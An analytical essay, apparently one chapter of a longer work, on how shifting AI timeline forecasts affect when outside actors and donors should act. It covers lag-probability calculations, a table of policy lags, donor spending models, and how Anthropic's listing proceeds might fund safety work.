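AI could also pass one of these milestones without transforming the economy for years. Alexander estimates the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a survey of economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public by Ezra Karger and colleagues. Only the AI industry insiders expected economic growth above 4% a year, even if AI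 progressed rapidly. Growth of 4% would be a boom for a rich country, but China grew faster than that for decades.

The relevant date in an AI timeline depends on the kind of influence. Staff lose most of their leverage once a developer would rather do without them, even if AI has not yet changed hospitals and farms. A rule about how employers use AI could still be useful if it came years later.

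### How the forecasts moved

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how forecast AGI timelines shortened after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, lengthened as 2025 went on, and shortened again in early 2026.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts by more than a year in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved the median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and from early 2032 to mid-2030 for Eli Lifland. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed little in August. Its third forecaster, Brendan Halstead,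 gave an automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

Less than three months later, Lifland moved his median for the harder milestone, a superhuman researcher, from about 2030 to 2027. The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecasting model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

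Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, guesses that researchers' work would now have to speed up about tenfold to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so if AI improves only the methods, they have to advance two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments, and AI doesn't supply more chips for experiments. If work and experiments matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra's guess is higher because the easy discoveries also run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

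Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated in several ways, and most of the results fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, which outsiders mostly can't check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much slower trend at other companies. OpenAI's own work is messier than a test that a computer can mark, and the length of task that AI could complete in that work at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's benchmark trend implied.

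Over the past 18 months, though, people who expected slow progress have been wrong more often. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

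Company leaders' forecasts were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they predicted would take six months usually took six to 18 months. If Amodei's January projection slips in the same proportion, AI that does most software engineering would arrive between mid-2026 and early 2029.

This record favours fairly short timelines, but it covers benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, which are different from replacing a research team. A group that can move its forecast by years in each direction within twelve months is also very uncertain, whatever its latest median. It makes sense to test any plan against several medians.

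### Whether a measure takes effect in time

Suppose transformative AI has the same chance of arriving in every year that it has not yet arrived, with a median of *m* years from now. A measure with a lag of *L* years then takes effect in time with probability:

chance in time = 2^(−L ÷ m)

Suppose the median time until transformative AI is *m* years, and the chance that there is still time to act halves every *m* years. If the median is two years, a measure that takes one year has a 71% chance of being completed in time, and one that takes four years has a 25% chance. With a median of five years, the chances are 87% and 57%, and with a median of fifteen, they are 95% and 83%.

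The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, which corresponds to a median of roughly nine to 22 months. Hassabis's estimate is close to the five-year case. Fifteen years falls between Alexander's median and the expert panel's.

The lags in this table come from cases between 2018 and 2026, except for the shareholder vote, which is the earliest that someone who bought at Anthropic's listing could expect:

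| Means of influence | Lag | Median 2 years | Median 5 years | Median 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic, after the Hugging Face attack | 3 months | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| State review of OpenAI's restructuring | 1 year | 71% | 87% | 95% |
| First vote on a new Anthropic shareholder's proposal | 1.5 years | 59% | 81% | 93% |
| California's SB 53, counting from the vetoed SB 1047 | 2 years | 50% | 76% | 91% |
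| Boeing shareholders' suit, from the first crash | 3 years | 35% | 66% | 87% |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 4.3 years | 23% | 55% | 82% |
| Alphabet shareholders' suit over Google+ | 5.3 years | 16% | 48% | 78% |

These are the chances that a measure would arrive in time, assuming it succeeds. A shareholder proposal at Anthropic, for example, will probably fail, and it would not bind the company even if it passed.

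The faster measures are also weaker. Evaluators gained access to Anthropic within months, but they can't stop a training run, and they need time to find anything. METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration took 11 weeks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Adding about three months to the lag lowers the 92% to 84%.

If the median forecast for transformative AI is two years away, a law as slow as the EU's would have to do about four times as much good as evaluator access to be equally worth pursuing, but if the median is fifteen years away, it would need to do only a fifth more. So people who agree about what each measure would achieve can still disagree about which to work on, only because they expect transformative AI at different times.

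Measures that slow development give all the others more time to take effect. Assuming again a median of two years until transformative AI, a six-month pause by developers would raise the chance that a law with a two-year lag arrives in time from 50% to 59%, provided legislators kept working during the pause. A campaign that drafts its bill and recruits its sponsors a year before it has the votes could cut the lag to one year, raising the chance to 71% even without a pause.

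### Where the constant chance misleads

A constant yearly chance of transformative AI arriving is easy to calculate with but unlikely to be right. If AI is speeding up its own development, the chance should rise as the models improve. If transformative AI were certain to arrive between one and three years from now, the median would still be two years, but a measure with a one-year lag would be sure to take effect in time and one with a four-year lag would be sure to come too late.

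Alexander's forecast also departs from the model by putting 25% on AGI by 2027. A constant yearly chance with a median of eight years would put only about 12% on the first year and a half. Yet he also leaves 25% for dates after 2045. Someone with this view thinks current methods may work very soon, and that if they don't, the remaining problem is probably hard.

Uncertainty about the median produces the same pattern. Someone who thinks medians of two and fifteen years are equally likely has an overall median of 4.7 years. If transformative AI had a constant chance of arriving each year, with that overall median, a measure that takes ten years would have a 23% chance of being ready in time. Averaging the results for the two-year and fifteen-year medians gives 33%. Slow measures such as treaties and new agencies therefore have better prospects than a single median suggests, because much of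 their value lies in the cases where AI takes longest.

The calculation also treats a measure as having no value until it takes effect. Companies often prepare for a law before it binds them, so a law that takes effect late may already have done some good.

### When waiting wins

Arriving in time is only part of what an outside actor should care about. The value of acting at a given date is roughly:

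value = leverage at that date × chance of taking effect in time × chance that the effect lasts

The invented example at the start of the argument for urgency compared acting now with acting in 2029. By 2029 the actor would have half as much leverage, but all of its gains would last, whereas only a third of the gains made today would. Without a deadline, waiting was better, by 50% to 33%. But transformative AI might arrive during the three-year wait. If the median time to its arrival is two years, waiting keeps 35% of its value, which reduces the 50% to 18% and makes acting now clearly better. If the median is fifteen years, waiting is still better, by 44% to 33%. The two options are equal when the median is about five years.

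If the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving is constant, a long lag before a measure takes effect reduces the value of acting now and the value of acting later in the same proportion. Slow institutions are therefore a reason to doubt that a measure is worth starting, but they don't by themselves favour starting it this year over next year unless the chance of arrival is rising.

Outsiders may also wait in order to learn which rule works best. Suppose their leverage halves every three years. For a one-year delay to be worthwhile, it has to make the eventual rule 1.8 times as valuable if the median time to transformative AI is two years, 1.4 times if it is five, and 1.3 times if it is fifteen. A campaigner choosing blindly between two rules, only one of which works, would gain enough in all three cases if a year of tests raised the chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 90%. If the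 campaigner was already 75% sure, the same tests would not justify the delay, even with a median of fifteen years.

Research on how to test models may still be worth waiting for, since METR could not rule out a higher risk at Anthropic even with unusual access. It is probably not worth delaying action to get a clearer view of who should sit on a safety committee. Outsiders can often avoid choosing between acting and waiting by securing the legal power now and settling the details later, as *Radical Optionality* recommends.

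The argument so far assumes that leverage falls steadily, but the attack on Hugging Face raised it within weeks. An actor who can move quickly therefore has more reason to keep some resources in reserve than one who needs a year to organise.

### When donors should spend

Donors face the same choice about money, and researchers have studied it for over a decade. Toby Ord's *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014) examines which kinds of work lose value when people do them early. Work on the details of a distant risk often does, because nobody yet knows what form the risk will take. Three other kinds are more valuable early: setting a field's direction, which is easier while the field is small; building skills, which people can then use for longer; and growing a movement, which can then recruit more people. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so hiring ten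 times as many people at the end can't replace the lost years. Ord expected the work to take decades and recommended putting more of the early effort into direction, skills and growth. With only two years left, training a new generation of researchers looks much less attractive.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015) argues that donors neglect the possibility that AI comes early. If it comes late, many other people will have time to work on the problem, and extra work has diminishing returns. If it comes early, only the work done now will count.

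As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives when the world has spent $5 billion on safety, and a 90% chance that it arrives after $100 billion. If each 1% increase in total spending brings the same benefit, the expected value of another billion in each case is proportional to the probability of that case divided by its total spending. This gives 0.1 ÷ 5 = 0.02 for the early case and 0.9 ÷ 100 = 0.009 for the late one. A donor should therefore give more weight to the early case, even though it's nine times less likely.

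The main argument for saving comes from the economist Philip Trammell. His paper *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (2021) considers donors who care about the future as much as the present but share a cause with less patient donors. The impatient donors already fund the best immediate opportunities, so a patient donor can often do more good by investing and then spending after the impatient donors' money has run down.

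But a patient donor must still allow for the chance that the money becomes useless. In a simple version of this kind of model, where each doubling of spending brings the same benefit, a donor with no other reason to hurry should spend a share of the fund each year equal to the chance that the money becomes useless that year. If transformative AI would make the money useless for influencing developers, the donor should spend 29% a year if the median time to transformative AI is two years, 13% if it is five and 4.5% if it is fifteen. In this version, the return on investments does not affect these percentages.

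Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model specifically for AI in *The Optimal Timing of Spending on AGI Safety Work* (2022). Donors start with money that earns interest, and can spend it on research or on influence over the people developing AI. Research and influence both build up with diminishing returns and lose value over time. Success depends on how much of each the donors have when AGI arrives. Users can enter their own views on when AGI will arrive and how hard the safety problem is.

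For most of the assumptions Cook and Corlouer tried, donors as a group should have been spending at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that donors were spending at most 3%. The best schedule did 5–15% better than spending only the interest, which is a modest gain given how much the assumptions matter. The model also treats donors as one group with one plan, and nobody has good data on how much influence a million dollars buys.

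Together, these models favour spending soon if a donor takes short timelines seriously, and Gan's model of safety compute also favours spending soon. Trammell's argument is strongest where impatient donors have already funded the best opportunities, which is hard to believe of a field whose needs change every few months.

### The money from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's listing could release more money for AI safety than donors have ever had. The co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, a share worth roughly $110 billion at the offering price. That would pay for Anthropic's safety compute for about 150 years at the rate implied by its July measurement. According to Boston 25 News, the company has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund; 5% was worth about $48 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Much of the money may go to other causes,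 such as global health.

Neither pledge sets a public deadline for spending the money, and a charity can't use donated shares to pay salaries until it is allowed to sell them. The founders sold about $2 billion of stock in the offering. If their pledge covers those proceeds, about $1.6 billion could reach charities now. Most of the rest has to wait for the restrictions on insiders' sales to lift in stages during the first half of 2027.

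Selling the shares is only the first step. Suppose it takes six months for a charity to get cash, a year to hire staff and choose grants, and another year for the grants to affect a developer. With that total lag of two and a half years, the money has a 42% chance of taking effect in time if the median AI timeline is two years, 71% if it is five and 89% if it is fifteen. So the money would probably take effect in time, but on the AI Futures Project's forecasts most of it would be too late.

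The founders could shorten the lag by committing money to specific recipients now, so that those recipients can hire before the money arrives. Other donors can act even sooner. If they expect tens of billions of dollars to arrive in 2028, Cotton-Barratt's argument implies that they should spend much of their own money before then, because it will be a smaller share of the total afterward.

A funder's legal form also affects how much it must spend. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, so one that kept to this minimum would have spent about a tenth of its money after two years.

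Recipients also need to stay independent of the company whose shares fund their work. A charity with $1 billion in Anthropic stock would lose $100 million if it won a rule that cut the share price by 10%. Its staff may believe this doesn't affect them, but outsiders would have reason to doubt it. Selling the shares at once removes that conflict but gives up an advantage, since the stock will probably be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work is most urgent. That advantage is small if the charity then has only months to spend the gains.

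Selling their shares would not end the influence Anthropic's founders have as donors. An evaluator that hopes for a second grant from them may soften its criticism of Anthropic, even if it takes no money from the company. METR's policy of refusing payment from developers would protect it less if most of its donations came from people who run one. The founders could give the money irrevocably to a body whose board they do not choose, with grants long enough that recipients can publish findings that embarrass Anthropic and still pay their staff. They could also leave the funding of evaluators and campaigners who work on Anthropic to other donors.

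### Whether the claim can be proved wrong

A sceptic can fairly object that the claim that the window is closing fits any outcome, and so is no help in predicting what will happen. People made this claim in 2023 and are making it now, and if nothing dramatic happens by 2030, they can say that the real window closes in 2033.

The constant-chance model has this fault if its user never changes the median. With a two-year median, transformative AI would still be two years away after ten years without it. The user can avoid this by updating the probability of each possible median as time passes. Someone who starts out thinking that medians of two and fifteen years are equally likely should, after four years without transformative AI, give the two-year median a probability of only 23%.

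Parts of the claim are already easy to check. Anthropic's share structure was open to change before November 19, 2026 and is much harder to change now. California's attorney general could withhold consent from OpenAI's restructuring until October 2025. Both windows closed on known dates, so repeated warnings about closing windows aren't necessarily false alarms.

The Longterm Wiki's claim that 2025 to 2028 may be the last period of real influence is vaguer, but outsiders could still test it. In 2026, an incident in which nobody was hurt led to employee-like access for evaluators within three months. The claim would look right if a similar incident in 2030 led only to a press release, but leverage would not have fallen if the incident led to an outside body gaining the power to stop a training run.

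Forecasts of AI itself need definitions before anyone can score them. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, although the report grades its own predictions every year. The AI Futures Project's forecast is much easier to test. Suppose its supporters think a superhuman AI researcher has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and sceptics think the chance is 10% (both figures are invented). If it does not arrive by then, someone who had trusted the two sides equally should lower their trust in the supporters from 50% to 25%.

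The forecast assumes no substantial slowdown, which gives its supporters one legitimate excuse for a missed date. If governments imposed a long pause, for example, a miss would prove little. Forecasters should say beforehand how much delay would count, so that the excuse isn't misused. Anthropic's six-week delay could explain a miss of a few weeks, but not one of three years.

False alarms can also do harm, because officials who rush through a weak law in 2027 may not listen to warnings in 2029. Mowshowitz rejects both plans that assume the crucial events will come after 2027 and plans that fail if they do. A campaign that can use an incident next spring and still pay its staff in 2031 would avoid both problems.

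Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a forecast that can be checked within months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the prediction specific enough to test and, before the autumn's evidence, gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. If it proves wrong, that would be evidence against Anthropic's forecasting, but only slight evidence against forecasts for the end of 2027.
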